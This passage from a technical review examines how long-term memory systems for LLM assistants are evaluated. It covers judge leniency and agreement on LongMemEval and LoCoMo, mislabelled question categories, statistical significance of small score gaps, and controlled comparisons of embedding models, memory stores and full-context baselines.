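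LongMemEval has had less scrutiny. In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, Chanhnourack (2026) examined the failures of a retrieval system that the author develops commercially. With Grok 4.6 as the answer model, the system missed 24 LongMemEval-S questions in one run and 26 in another. Chanhnourack lists eight of the missed questions as having doubtful reference answers, one clearly defective and seven borderline. The audit suggests that a sizeable share of the answers still marked wrong for the best systems is open to dispute, though it doesn't give an error rate for the benchmark, because checking only failures cannot reveal faulty reference answers that the system matched.

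### Deliberately wrong answers

The Penfield auditors also tested the judge. For each of the 1,540 questions, they generated a deliberately wrong but on-topic reply and had GPT-4o-mini grade it with the settings and prompts of published evaluations. The judge accepted 62.81% of these replies.

The result depends heavily on the kind of mistake. The judge caught about 89% of replies that gave a wrong name or date. The wrong replies it accepted were vague ones that identified the right topic but left out every specific detail. For the invented user from the first section, who taught chemistry, the judge would probably reject "You taught physics" but might well accept "You talked about your teaching job." A system that finds the right conversation but extracts nothing useful from it tends to produce vague replies like the second.

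The judge was probably following its instructions. *Cognis* (2026) prints a LoCoMo judge prompt, adapted from Mem0's, that tells the model to be generous and to accept any reply that "touches on the same topic" as the reference, so a vague reply qualifies.

Newer evaluations can be lenient in other ways. In the LoCoMo rubric of *HEAMS* (2026), a reply passes if it contains one correct item from a list, a date may be off by up to 14 days, and a duration by up to half. The judge also sees the supporting messages and may use them to accept a reply that contradicts the reference, but never to reject a reply. These rules would accept correct replies to the faulty questions, but also many replies that show poor memory, such as one that names only one of three jobs when the question asks for all of them. *HEAMS* presents the rules as part of its protocol and does not claim that the accepted answers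 are fully equivalent to the reference.

### Agreement with people on ordinary answers

Wu and colleagues found 97% agreement between LongMemEval's judge and human experts. This may be compatible with another judge accepting 63% of wrong answers, because the two tests differ in almost every respect. LongMemEval's judge was GPT-4o rather than GPT-4o-mini, and its basic instructions reject a reply that contains only part of the required information, which rules out most vague replies. The experts also marked replies that real answer models had produced, and most of these replies were probably clearly right or clearly wrong.

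Later checks of ordinary answers also report high agreement between the judge and people. *REMem* (2026) and *EverMemOS* (2026), which each introduce a memory system, compared the two on small samples. *EvalMem* (2026), a framework for diagnosing memory errors, compared them on answers pooled from three benchmarks. *LazyMem*'s annotators checked every mark in its main comparison.

| Source | Judge | Marks checked | Agreement (%) |
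|---|---|---|---|
| *EverMemOS* | GPT-4o-mini | 25 LoCoMo answers, five raters each | 98.4 |
| *EverMemOS* | GPT-4o-mini | 25 LongMemEval answers, five raters each | 99.2 |
| *EvalMem* | GPT-5-mini | 120 answers, three benchmarks | 96.7 |
| *REMem* | Not named | 100 LoCoMo answers | 93 |
| *LazyMem* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3,768 LoCoMo marks | 92.2 |
| *LazyMem* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,300 LongMemEval marks | 97.4 |

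Overall agreement is a weak test of whether a judge catches wrong answers, because it also depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with:

Agreement = share right × acceptance rate for right answers + share wrong × rejection rate for wrong answers

In the *REMem* sample, people marked 71 answers right and 29 wrong. The judge rejected two of the 71 and accepted five of the 29, mostly incomplete lists and mistakes about time. It therefore agreed with people on 93% of all answers but accepted 17% of the wrong ones.

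The *EverMemOS* check on LoCoMo provides even less evidence about wrong answers. It reports 98.4% raw agreement and a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.891. Together these imply that about 92% of the answers were right, so the sample of 25 contained roughly two wrong ones.

How much the judge inflates a system's score depends on how many of the system's mistakes are vague. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the judge accepts all 80, and a quarter of the 20 mistakes are vague. At Penfield's acceptance rates, 63% for vague mistakes and 11% for specific ones, the judge accepts about five of the mistakes and the score is 84.8%. A second system that also answers 80 correctly, but whose mistakes are half vague, would score 87.4%, which is 2.6 points higher.

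### Changing the judge or its instructions

A judge can also be too strict. In the *LazyMem* check, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 294 errors on LoCoMo, and in 293 of them it rejected a correct answer. For example, it rejected "3 weddings" when the reference was "3", and it rejected a correct answer because the reply added that no exact date was given. The annotators could see the judge's marks, which may have made them more likely to agree, so the true number of errors could be higher.

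These rejections affected some systems more than others. With Qwen3-32B as the answer model, correcting them raised LightMem, which extracts facts, from 47% to 58% on the 314 questions. NanoMemory, which writes its notes after the question arrives, rose from 68% to 72%. Raw retrieval with 20 messages rose from 67% to 74%, putting it two points ahead of NanoMemory instead of one point behind.

Large gaps between systems usually remain when the judge changes, though their size varies. *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) had four judges mark the same LongMemEval-S answers from its own system, MemLoc, and from Memory-R1. MemLoc led by 22.8 points with GPT-4o as judge and by 28.4 with GPT-5. In *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations* (2026), four judges differed in strictness on 100 LoCoMo questions but all ranked the same method first.

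Changing the judge can reverse a small gap between two models. Chanhnourack compared answers by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on LongMemEval-S. Opus led by 479 to 474 with GPT-4o as the judge but trailed by 469 to 471 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reversal came entirely from the 30 abstention questions, on which GPT-4o marked 27 of Opus's answers correct and Sonnet marked 20 correct. GPT-4o also changed three of its 500 marks when it graded the same Opus answers a second time.

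*Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026) describes a pilot on AMA-Bench, a benchmark of memory for agents, in which a second judge disagreed with the first on 59 of 193 answers. The second judge also accepted five of 54 deliberately wrong controls. The team therefore did not use the pilot's ranking of systems.

A benchmark's released code may also be at fault. BEAM is a benchmark of long chat histories whose smallest version has 20 conversations with 20 questions each. Its judge scores most replies 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of a list of criteria. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the released prompt did not show the judge the question. They added the question, along with a rule that a reply stating that the information is absent counts as responsive on abstention questions. Without that rule, a judge could penalise an assistant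 for correctly replying that the user never mentioned the requested detail. They also changed how the scorer matches events in questions about order. Their BEAM scores are therefore not comparable with scores from the released judge.

### Which questions are multi-hop?

LoCoMo's data file gives each question's type as a number. Evaluation code supplies the name, and different groups use different names. Bao and colleagues label 841 questions single-hop. *MemChain* (Ma, Tu and colleagues, 2026) labels the same 841 open-domain. mnem-bench, a published evaluation package, labels them temporal, and *ATANT v1.1* (2026), a critique of memory benchmarks, describes them as "narrative comprehension".

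| Category number | Questions | Bao and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | mnem-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 | Multi-hop | Single-hop | Single-hop |
| 2 | 321 | Temporal | Multi-hop | Multi-hop |
| 3 | 96 | Open-domain | Temporal | Open-domain |
| 4 | 841 | Single-hop | Open-domain | Temporal |

The records support the naming that Bao and colleagues use. The documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, includes a record from category 2. The question is when Caroline went to a support group, the conversation starts on 8 May 2023, and the answer is 7 May. The question is about a date and does not require combining facts from several sessions.

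That leaves categories 1 and 4, which differ in difficulty. When GPT-4o-mini read the full conversation, it answered 83.0% of category 4 correctly and 66.8% of category 1, as expected if category 4 questions need one fact and category 1 questions need several. The names in *MemChain* probably came from numbering the types in the order papers usually list them (single-hop, multi-hop, temporal and open-domain).

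The mix-up can change a paper's conclusions. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists its counts of test questions in the same mistaken order, and reports that training on LoCoMo gave its largest LoCoMo gains on "temporal" and "multi-hop" questions. Under the corrected names, those are open-domain and temporal questions, respectively, so the result is not evidence about combining facts.

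Labels can differ between rows of one table. In the *MemChain* results, A-Mem's "multi-hop" score is 18.75%, or 18 of 96 questions, while Mem0's is 16.31%, or 46 of 282. Neither percentage is possible with the other's question count, so the column compares open-domain questions for A-Mem with multi-hop questions for Mem0. Readers can catch many such cases by checking the counts, because each category has a distinct number of questions (841, 321, 282 or 96), whatever a paper calls it.

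### Why papers drop the 446 adversarial questions

*ATANT v1.1* reports that 444 of the 446 adversarial questions (category 5) have an empty reference answer, because the right response is to decline. A judge that compares replies with reference answers therefore has no answer to compare against for those 444 questions.

The evaluator for AutoMem, a memory system, compared each reply with the empty text and always counted a match, so the system scored 100% on the category. Its developers later added a GPT-4o judge for these questions and reported 95.74%.

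On the 446 questions in this category, LoCoMo's own rule gives a point when the model replies that no information is available. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026), a study of compressing conversations, leaves the category out because this rule rewards a system for losing information. A system that stored nothing and declined every question would get all 446 right, or 22.5% of the full 1,986, and would score close to zero on the other 1,540.

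Leaving the category out is therefore sensible if its replies are excluded from both the numerator and the denominator, even though the score then no longer penalizes invented answers. Papers differ on what else they remove. *The Sleeping Agent* also drops questions about images, leaving 1,501.

### How small a difference can be and still mean something

Even with a perfect key and judge, a score on 1,540 questions is only an estimate of how the system would do on other questions. If the questions were independent, the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* questions would be

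Standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,540), or about 1.0 percentage point, so a 95% interval extends about two points either way.

LoCoMo's questions are not independent, because about 154 of them share each of the 10 conversations. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, which depends on the number of questions per conversation, *m*, and the correlation ρ between marks on the same conversation:

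Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

No published study reports ρ for LoCoMo, but even a low value of 0.02 gives a design effect of 1 + 153 × 0.02, or 4.06. This roughly doubles the standard error, to about 2.0 points, and means the 1,540 questions are only as informative as about 380 independent ones. Two separately measured scores at this level could easily differ by four or five points by chance.

A paired test does better, because it compares two systems question by question. Questions that both get right or both get wrong drop out, and with them goes much of the effect of hard conversations and faulty references. If only the first system is right on *b* questions and only the second on *c*, then

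Difference = (b − c) / n, with a standard error of about √(b + c) / n

Suppose two systems disagree on 150 of the 1,540 questions, and the first wins 82 of these. It leads by 14 questions, or 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8 points. Treating the scores as separate samples would give a standard error of 1.4 points. The paired test is more precise, but it still can't distinguish this lead from chance.

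This matters for the margins under one point in Bao and colleagues' LoCoMo results. Their 0.95-point lead over MemMachine with GPT-4o-mini is about 15 questions. That lead would be significant at the 5% level only if one system was right and the other wrong on no more than about 55 questions. Each system misses between 168 and 183, so they would have to miss nearly all the same ones, which is unlikely for systems built so differently. The significance test also needs both systems' marks on every question, and these are seldom available for scores copied from an earlier paper.

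The paired formula still treats questions as independent. Chanhnourack avoided this assumption on LoCoMo by resampling whole conversations, drawing 10 at a time with replacement and recomputing the difference between two versions of the same system. The 95% intervals for the difference in word-overlap scores on the final answer line were about ±1.2 points. If judge accuracy behaves similarly, LoCoMo's 10 conversations are too few to resolve a lead under one point.

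LongMemEval-S has a separate history for each question, so clustering is less of a concern, but the benchmark has only 500 questions. Chanhnourack's two best answer models on it, Opus and Grok, got 479 and 476 right. Opus alone was right on 13 questions and Grok alone on 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.68). A repeat of the Opus run scored four questions lower.

Comparisons by question type are even weaker. Penfield's *Proposal*, the auditors' plan for a new benchmark, reports that 56% of comparisons between systems on a single LoCoMo category are indistinguishable from noise. This is plausible given the category sizes. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 2.7 points on the 282 multi-hop questions and 4.7 on the 96 open-domain ones, without accounting for questions that share a conversation.

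## Experiments that change one component at a time

The cause of a gap between two scores can be unclear even when the gap is too large to be due to chance. Mem0 and a retrieval baseline, for example, may differ in what they store, how they search it, how much text they give the answer model and which embedding model they use. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one of these components and keep the rest the same, so any change in the score must come from that component. Wang's MemDelta experiments, published in June 2026, do this on a small scale.

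### MemDelta's seven conditions

Wang used LongMemEval-S, with GPT-4o-mini as both answer model and judge, and supplied the history in seven ways.

| Condition | What the answer model receives | Questions | Accuracy (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | The question alone | 500 | 2.2 | 1.0–3.6 |
| Random passages | About 5,000 tokens drawn at random | 500 | 3.2 | 1.8–4.8 |
| Self-written notes | Notes of up to 4,096 tokens that the model updates after each session | 100 | 42.0 | 32.0–52.0 |
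| Raw-history retrieval, weaker embedding model | The ten best 512-token passages | 500 | 47.2 | 42.8–51.4 |
| Full context | The whole history, about 115,000 tokens | 500 | 49.8 | 45.6–54.0 |
| Raw-history retrieval, stronger embedding model | The ten best 512-token passages | 500 | 53.4 | 49.0–57.8 |
| Mem0 | The ten best extracted facts | 88 | 72.7 | Not given |

Each question went through the same five steps in each condition.

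1. Start with an empty store, so that nothing carries over from another question.
2. Feed in the question's sessions, and record the time, model calls and money spent.
3. Search the store and build the prompt.
4. Ask the answer model, with a fixed prompt and the randomness setting at zero.
5. Have the judge mark the reply right or wrong against the reference answer.

Because the conditions share their questions, Wang could compare them question by question with McNemar's test, a paired test.

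The rows with fewer than 500 questions can't be compared directly with the others, because LongMemEval's file is sorted by question type. The notes condition covered only the first 100 questions, of which 70 ask for a fact the user stated in one session and 30 are multi-session. Retrieval with the weaker embedding model got 53 of those 70 right and at least 2 of the 30. It therefore scored at least 55% on these 100 questions, compared with 42% for the notes. That gap of at least 13 points is larger than the 5-point gap between their overall scores.

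### What the no-memory and random-passage conditions show

Retrieval with the weaker embedding model scored 44 points higher than the random passages, although both gave the answer model about the same amount of text. Nearly all of its benefit therefore comes from finding relevant passages.

The no-memory score of 2.2% is 11 correct answers. Eight of these answer questions about something the assistant said, probably because the model sometimes makes the same suggestion again. The score is still suspiciously low. A model with no history should get most of the 30 abstention questions right by saying that it doesn't know, but Wang's breakdown by type implies that it got at most one right. The most likely cause is the judge, which was given the reference and the reply but not the question, and may have marked "I don't know" as wrong.

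If the judge had accepted those refusals, the no-memory score would be about 8%. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) reports 9.0% on the same benchmark with two Qwen models and 17.6% with GPT-5.6 Luna. On PersonaMem-v2, where the model picks one of four replies, its no-memory scores ranged from 20.9% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from random picking. A no-memory score therefore applies only to the answer model, judge and question format that produced it.

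### Swapping the embedding model

Wang ran the retrieval baseline twice with identical code, changing only the embedding model. The weaker model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns each passage into 384 numbers, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small turns it into 1,536. Switching to the OpenAI model raised accuracy from 47.2% to 53.4%, a gain of 31 questions (p = 0.004). Together, the gain and the p-value imply that roughly 70 answers went from wrong to right and about 40 from right to wrong.

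One question is how long the user's commute is, and the answer is 45 minutes each way. With MiniLM, the search found a passage that mentions "an hour each way" in another context, and the model repeated that figure. With the stronger embedding model, the search found the right passage.

The embedding model also determined whether Mem0 looked useful. Wang ran Mem0 on the same first 100 questions and left out 12 runs that crashed. These are the results on the remaining 88.

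| Condition | Correct, of 88 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | 53 | 60.2 |
| Retrieval, MiniLM | 54 | 61.4 |
| Mem0 | 64 | 72.7 |
| Retrieval, text-embedding-3-small | 65 | 73.9 |

Mem0 leads retrieval by ten questions with the weaker embedding model, MiniLM, but trails it by one with the stronger model. Someone who ran only the MiniLM baseline would have attributed an 11-point gain to Mem0's fact extraction, but the stronger embedding model raised retrieval's score by slightly more without any extraction.

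Mem0 could still be better than retrieval in general. The 90% interval for the one-question difference runs from 10.8 points against Mem0 to 8.4 in its favour. The 88 questions come from only two of the six types, and 68 of them need only a single fact. Wang could not afford to run Mem0 on temporal and knowledge-update questions, where extracted facts might help more. The comparison between Mem0 and the stronger baseline also changes a second component, the embedding model, because Mem0 used OpenAI's older text-embedding-ada-002, but this change is probably small.

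### What holding the rest fixed allows

Write *A*(*m*, *r*) for the accuracy with stored memory *m* and search method *r*. If researchers keep the search method fixed, then

Effect of storing summaries = *A*(summaries, *r*) − *A*(raw passages, *r*)

Since nothing else changed, researchers can attribute the difference to the summaries, but only for that search method, answer model and set of questions. If the effects of components added up, the difference would be the same for every *r*, and one experiment would be enough. If the difference varies with *r*, the two components interact. Researchers have to test several combinations to find out whether this happens.

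*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) tests every combination of three ways of storing a conversation and three ways of searching it. GPT-5-mini answers LoCoMo's 1,540 questions under each combination, always from five retrieved items. The third search method pools results from the other two and has GPT-5.2 pick the best.

| Stored memory | Search by meaning (%) | Keyword search, BM25 (%) | Both, with reranking (%) |
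|---|---|---|---|
| Raw three-turn passages | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts, as in Mem0 | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| One summary per session | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

Replacing raw passages with summaries lowers the score by 7.8 points when the system searches by meaning and raises it by 3.5 when it searches by keyword. A team that tested only one search method would confidently conclude that summaries hurt or that they help, depending on the method.

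Yuan and colleagues conclude that the search method matters far more than the storage method, with average differences of 20 points for search and 3 to 8 for storage. The contrast is less sharp under BM25, where their three stores differ by 13.3 points. The amount of text in five retrieved items also depends on the store. A LoCoMo conversation has about 27 sessions, so five session summaries cover nearly a fifth of it, while five raw passages cover only 15 of about 600 turns. This probably explains some of the summaries' advantage under BM25, since even a poor search has a fair chance of including the right session.

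### Six memory systems and three forms of raw history

Zhou and colleagues published the largest study of this kind in October 2026. They tested six explicit-memory systems on LongMemEval-S and BEAM-100K, the smallest version of BEAM. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, wrote the memories and answered the questions, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

The systems cover most of the common designs. Mem0 and LightMem extract short facts, and SimpleMem does too but also has a language model plan each search. MemoryBank keeps the original turns along with a summary of each session. A-Mem writes notes and links them together, and HyperMem sorts topics, episodes and facts into layers. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues indexed the raw history as single turns, as user turns only, and as pairs of a user turn and its reply. They searched each form with MiniLM and with a newer embedding model,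 Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and passed along the ten best items.

In the first stage, each memory system mostly ran as its makers had set it up.

| Method | LongMemEval-S (%) | BEAM-100K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All turns, MiniLM | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| All turns, Qwen3-Embedding | 78.0 | 56.0 |
| User turns, MiniLM | 65.6 | 54.8 |
| User turns, Qwen3-Embedding | 72.0 | 55.9 |
| Turn pairs, MiniLM | 62.8 | 52.3 |
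| Turn pairs, Qwen3-Embedding | 63.8 | 53.2 |
| LightMem | 64.0 | 51.5 |
| HyperMem | 61.8 | 40.1 |
| Mem0 | 57.0 | 42.7 |
| MemoryBank | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| A-Mem | 47.4 | 33.5 |
| SimpleMem | 46.4 | 29.0 |

The best retrieval setting beat the best memory system by 14.0 points on LongMemEval-S and by 2.3 on BEAM-100K. The BEAM lead could easily be chance, since a score near 55% on 400 independent questions has a standard error of about 2.5 points. On LongMemEval-S, whether LightMem beats retrieval over all turns again depends on the baseline's embedding model. LightMem leads by 0.8 points when the baseline uses MiniLM and trails by 14 when it uses Qwen3-Embedding.

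These scores understate how well some of the memory systems perform. A-Mem, SimpleMem and HyperMem kept their own answer prompts, which omit the date of the question, and many of LongMemEval's temporal questions depend on that date. He and colleagues, who gave every system the same prompt, measured 70.4% for A-Mem and 60.2% for SimpleMem even with a 4-billion-parameter answer model, Qwen3.5-4B. They also found that default settings can lower a system's score substantially. With GPT-5.6 Luna, A-Mem rose from 73.0% to 84.0% when the answer model received 15 notes instead of the default five. With Qwen3.6-27B, MemOS, another memory system, rose from 45.6% to 76.6% when they turned on a reranking step that is off by default.

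### The same stores under 64 settings

In the second stage, Zhou and colleagues kept the stored memories exactly as they were, gave all systems one answer prompt, and varied the search and the context budget. They used eight search methods:

- BM25
- SPLADE-v3, a keyword search with learned word weights
- three embedding models
- BM25 combined with each of the three

They also used eight budgets, four by item count (3, 5, 10 or 20) and four by token count (200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000), which gives 64 settings for each system.

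Raw history still came out ahead overall on both benchmarks, and the version with only user turns did best on average. With Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and a 1,000-token budget, the best raw-history baseline scored 73.2% on LongMemEval-S against 69.0% for the best memory system, and 57.7% against 54.4% on BEAM-100K. The lead was much smaller than in the first stage, falling from 14 points to 4.2 on LongMemEval-S. Much of the original gap probably came from the prompts and the amount of text, since the winning baseline used about 1,800 tokens per question and LightMem about 700.

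Explicit memory systems beat raw history in some settings. On LongMemEval-S, a memory system scored higher at all four token budgets when the answer model was Qwen3-1.7B. With the larger answer models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-5-nano), a memory system scored higher at the tightest budget, 200 tokens. On BEAM-100K, this happened only with Qwen3-1.7B at 2,000 tokens. Memory systems also did better on a few question types, most clearly on questions about things the user never mentioned.

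Zhou and colleagues replaced each system's search method but kept the steps around it, so A-Mem still wrote its own keyword query and followed links between notes, and SimpleMem still planned several searches. The remaining difference between a memory system and raw history is therefore the combined effect of the stored memory and these search steps. This limitation is hard to avoid, because removing the steps would have tested a system that nobody uses.

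The model that writes the memories also affects the scores. When GPT-4o-mini rebuilt the BEAM-100K stores, Mem0 rose from 42.7% to 54.2%, while the other five systems changed by between −5.4 and +2.8 points. No system passed the best retrieval score of 56.2%, but Mem0 came close. Mem0's 2025 paper also used GPT-4o-mini, so the first run may have tested Mem0 with a model that did not suit its instructions.

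He and colleagues ran 11 memory systems on LongMemEval-S with three answer models. Raw-history retrieval with a second round of searching beat all 11 systems with each model, scoring 72.2% with Qwen3.5-4B, 81.4% with Qwen3.6-27B and 90.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna. A few systems, including A-Mem with all three models, beat retrieval that searched only once by up to two points. The Luna comparison used only 100 questions, so its two-point leads are differences of two questions.

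### LightMem and the meaning of "equal text"

Three months earlier, the Queensland team had examined one system, LightMem, more closely in *Reproducing LightMem* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). LightMem deletes less informative words from the user's messages, groups the messages by topic, and has a language model write short entries from each group. Because it ignores the assistant's messages, the team dropped the 56 LongMemEval-S questions about what the assistant had said and tested LightMem on the other 444, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the answer model and GPT-5.5 as the judge.

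LightMem reported 67.3% for its best setting and 60.8% for retrieval from the raw history. The reproduction got 70.7% and 67.3%, which cut the lead from 6.5 points to 3.4. Another published setting, which keeps only 40% of the words, scored 57.0%, below raw retrieval.

The team then kept the best LightMem store fixed and searched it with 11 methods. Accuracy ranged from 58.1% with BM25 to 75.5% with Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a spread of 17.4 points. The search method also determined whether LightMem beat raw retrieval. LightMem led by 3.4 points with MiniLM, which its makers had used, but trailed by 7.2 points with SPLADE-v3 (71.6% against 78.8%).

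Both of those comparisons gave the answer model ten items, but the token counts imply that a LightMem entry is a little over 40 tokens long and a raw user message nearly 90, so the raw baseline received about twice as much text. A comparison can therefore equalise the number of items or the number of tokens, but not both, and the choice changes the result. With equal numbers of items, raw retrieval generally scored higher. With about 330 tokens each, which is six LightMem entries or three raw messages, LightMem led by 5.5 points on average across the 11 search methods. The lead shrank at about 500 tokens and had disappeared at about 935.

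This also suggests why explicit memory led at 200 tokens in the October study. That budget holds two raw user messages but four or five LightMem entries, so the entries have more chances to include the evidence. Equal tokens is the relevant comparison for an assistant with very little room in its prompt. Most current models have room for far more than 935 tokens, and at those lengths the LightMem result favours neither approach on average.

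He et al. instead set each system's search depth so that the language model received at least as large a share of the system's store as it received of the raw history in the retrieval baseline. A system that compresses the history heavily can meet this rule with much less text than the baseline uses, so the rule may favour raw history, as equal item counts do.

### Flat stores and graphs

Some memory systems, including one version of Mem0, store the history as a graph, and papers disagree about whether this helps. *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, ACL 2026) tests the question stage by stage. Its flat store has one entry per session, made of a summary, facts and keywords. Its graph has one node per person, place or thing, with a written description.

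They ran both stores with Llama 3.1 8B writing the memories and answering the questions, then with GPT-4o-mini writing the memories and GPT-4o answering. They also varied whether the answer model received the five best original sessions, traced from the search results, or the 20 best memory entries themselves. These are the results on LongMemEval-S.

| Text given to the answer model | Models | Flat store (%) | Graph (%) | Graph minus flat |
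|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five original sessions | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4 | 62.0 | +0.6 |
| Five original sessions | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o | 76.0 | 89.2 | +13.2 |
| 20 memory entries | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0 | 51.8 | −5.2 |
| 20 memory entries | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |

The graph helps to find the right session but is a poor substitute for the session's text. Hu and colleagues explain that a flat entry gathers everything extracted from a session, while the description of one person or place holds much less, so 20 flat entries contain far more information than 20 descriptions. The LightMem study has the same problem of unequal text. On HaluMem, a benchmark with many changed facts, the graph did score higher with memory entries under the GPT models, by 63.2% to 56.5%, but it scored lower under Llama.

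The 13.2-point gain is harder to interpret than the change of sign. The graph raised the share of evidence sessions found in the top five results only from 92.8% to 96.9%. A question that needs four sessions fails if one is missing, so a small improvement in search can correct many answers, but 66 extra correct answers out of 500 still seems a lot. Hu and colleagues also changed the extraction, embedding and answer models at the same time, so it is unclear which change made the graph so much more useful than it was with Llama.

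Even "using a graph" covers more than one component. Linking entries that resembled each other, as A-Mem does, lowered the share of evidence found in the top five from 90.5% to 84.2%. The graph of described people and places raised it to 93.3%.

In their test of updating, letting the system revise old memories improved answers on HaluMem, whereas Bao and colleagues had found the opposite for Mem0 on LoCoMo. The results probably differ in large part because only HaluMem tests facts that change.

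### One swap in seven settings

Three of these studies include an experiment that changes only the embedding model, from MiniLM to Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. The effect ranges from zero to almost 15 points.

| Study | What the system searches | Benchmark | MiniLM (%) | Qwen3-Embedding (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, October | All turns | LongMemEval-S | 63.2 | 78.0 | +14.8 |
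| Zhou and colleagues, October | User turns | LongMemEval-S | 65.6 | 72.0 | +6.4 |
| Zhou and colleagues, October | Turn pairs | LongMemEval-S | 62.8 | 63.8 | +1.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues, October | All turns | BEAM-100K | 56.2 | 56.0 | −0.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues, July | LightMem entries | LongMemEval-S, 444 questions | 70.7 | 72.7 | +2.0 |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B | Raw passages, with BM25 and a reranker | LongMemEval-S | 74.6 | 77.6 | +3.0 |
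| He and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | Raw passages, with BM25 and a reranker | LongMemEval-S | 68.0 | 70.2 | +2.2 |

Wang's 6.2-point gain from a different swap falls in the middle of this range. The small effect in the last two rows makes sense because keyword search finds some of the passages that a weak embedding model misses, and the reranker then moves the useful ones to the top. A baseline with both components depends less on any one choice, so it is a safer standard for judging a memory system.

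Adding keyword search does not always help, though. In searches of the LightMem store, combining BM25 with MiniLM by a fixed formula, without a reranker, lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 66.7%. In searches of raw passages, He and colleagues gained five points with Qwen3.6-27B by adding BM25 and a reranker together.

The number of items retrieved can have opposite effects on different tasks. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), every type of memory did better on LoCoMo with 20 retrieved items than with one. On ALFWorld, where an agent carries out household tasks described in text, success fell as the number of items rose, and two simple retrieval methods did worse than the same agent with no memory.

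## How the full-context baseline changes with the model, the length of the history and the cost

In those experiments, retrieval over the raw history matched or beat most explicit-memory systems. The other main baseline, full context, has scored from 14% to 97% on LongMemEval-S, depending mostly on the model.

### Scores on LongMemEval

The highest scores come from *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a September report by Alibaba's MAI Team on a phone assistant. The team also ran other companies' models with the whole history in the prompt. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) tested two OpenAI models in March in *Beyond the Context Window*, and *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gives a score for DeepSeek-V4-Flash without its reasoning mode. The table lists models roughly from newest to oldest.

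| Answer model | Accuracy with full context (%) | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.1 | *Qwen-Planner-Agent* | September 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 95.4 | same | same |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.0 | same | same |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 94.8 | same | same |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.4 | same | same |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2 | same | same |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning | 66.6 | *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* | August 2026 |
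| GPT-5-mini | 82.4 | Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit | March 2026 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.2 | same | same |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, latest 100,000 tokens only | 22.2 | Zhou and colleagues | October 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 100 questions | 70.0 | Wang | June 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet, 300 questions | 14.0 | same | same |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.6 | Bao and colleagues | October 2026 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8 | Wang | June 2026 |
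| GPT-4o | 60.6 | Wu and colleagues | October 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.4 | same | same |

Some of these papers name the benchmark only as "LongMemEval", but they must have used the S version, since these models could read only part of an M history and would miss much of the evidence.

The Alibaba scores are probably a little too high. The team followed Mem0's evaluation protocol, under which Claude Opus 5 was marked correct on 1,497 of LoCoMo's 1,540 questions (97.20%). That is 56 more questions than penfieldlabs found to have sound reference answers. The LongMemEval score was 97.11%, which is not a whole number of questions out of 500, so the team either averaged several runs or left some questions out.

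The improvement since 2024 is large even after subtracting a few points. The newest models score higher on the full history than GPT-4o did on the evidence sessions alone (87.0%).

penfieldlabs objects that LongMemEval-S fits inside current context windows, so it does not separate memory from window size. In 2024 that was only half right, because the history fitted in GPT-4o's window and the model still missed four questions in ten. The objection is now much stronger. Claude Opus 5 leaves about three points for a memory system to gain, and the retrieval system that Chanhnourack develops scored 95.8% with the same answer model. LongMemEval-S can no longer show a worthwhile gain in accuracy over full context with models at this level.

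Smaller and older models score poorly with the full context. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026), an October comparison of ways to fill the context window, reports full-context scores between 19.2% for a Mistral model and 38.0% for GLM-4. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 22.2%. The cut to 100,000 tokens explains little of that, because Zhou and colleagues still gave the model 95,700 tokens per question on average, over four-fifths of the history. The same model scored 78.0% when it read ten retrieved turns, so it could answer most of the questions but often failed to find the evidence in the longer text.

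Model size does not explain the failure either. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters scored 89.4% with the full history in the Alibaba tests. That model may be from a newer generation, and the two teams used different prompts and judges. Reasoning before answering probably matters too, since Zhou's team ran Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, which has no reasoning mode.

### Swapping the answer model

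A gain over full context therefore depends on the answer model. Wang tested this by running full context and raw-history retrieval with three answer models, keeping the data, judge and retrieval code the same. Bao's team reports a similar pair of results on MEME.

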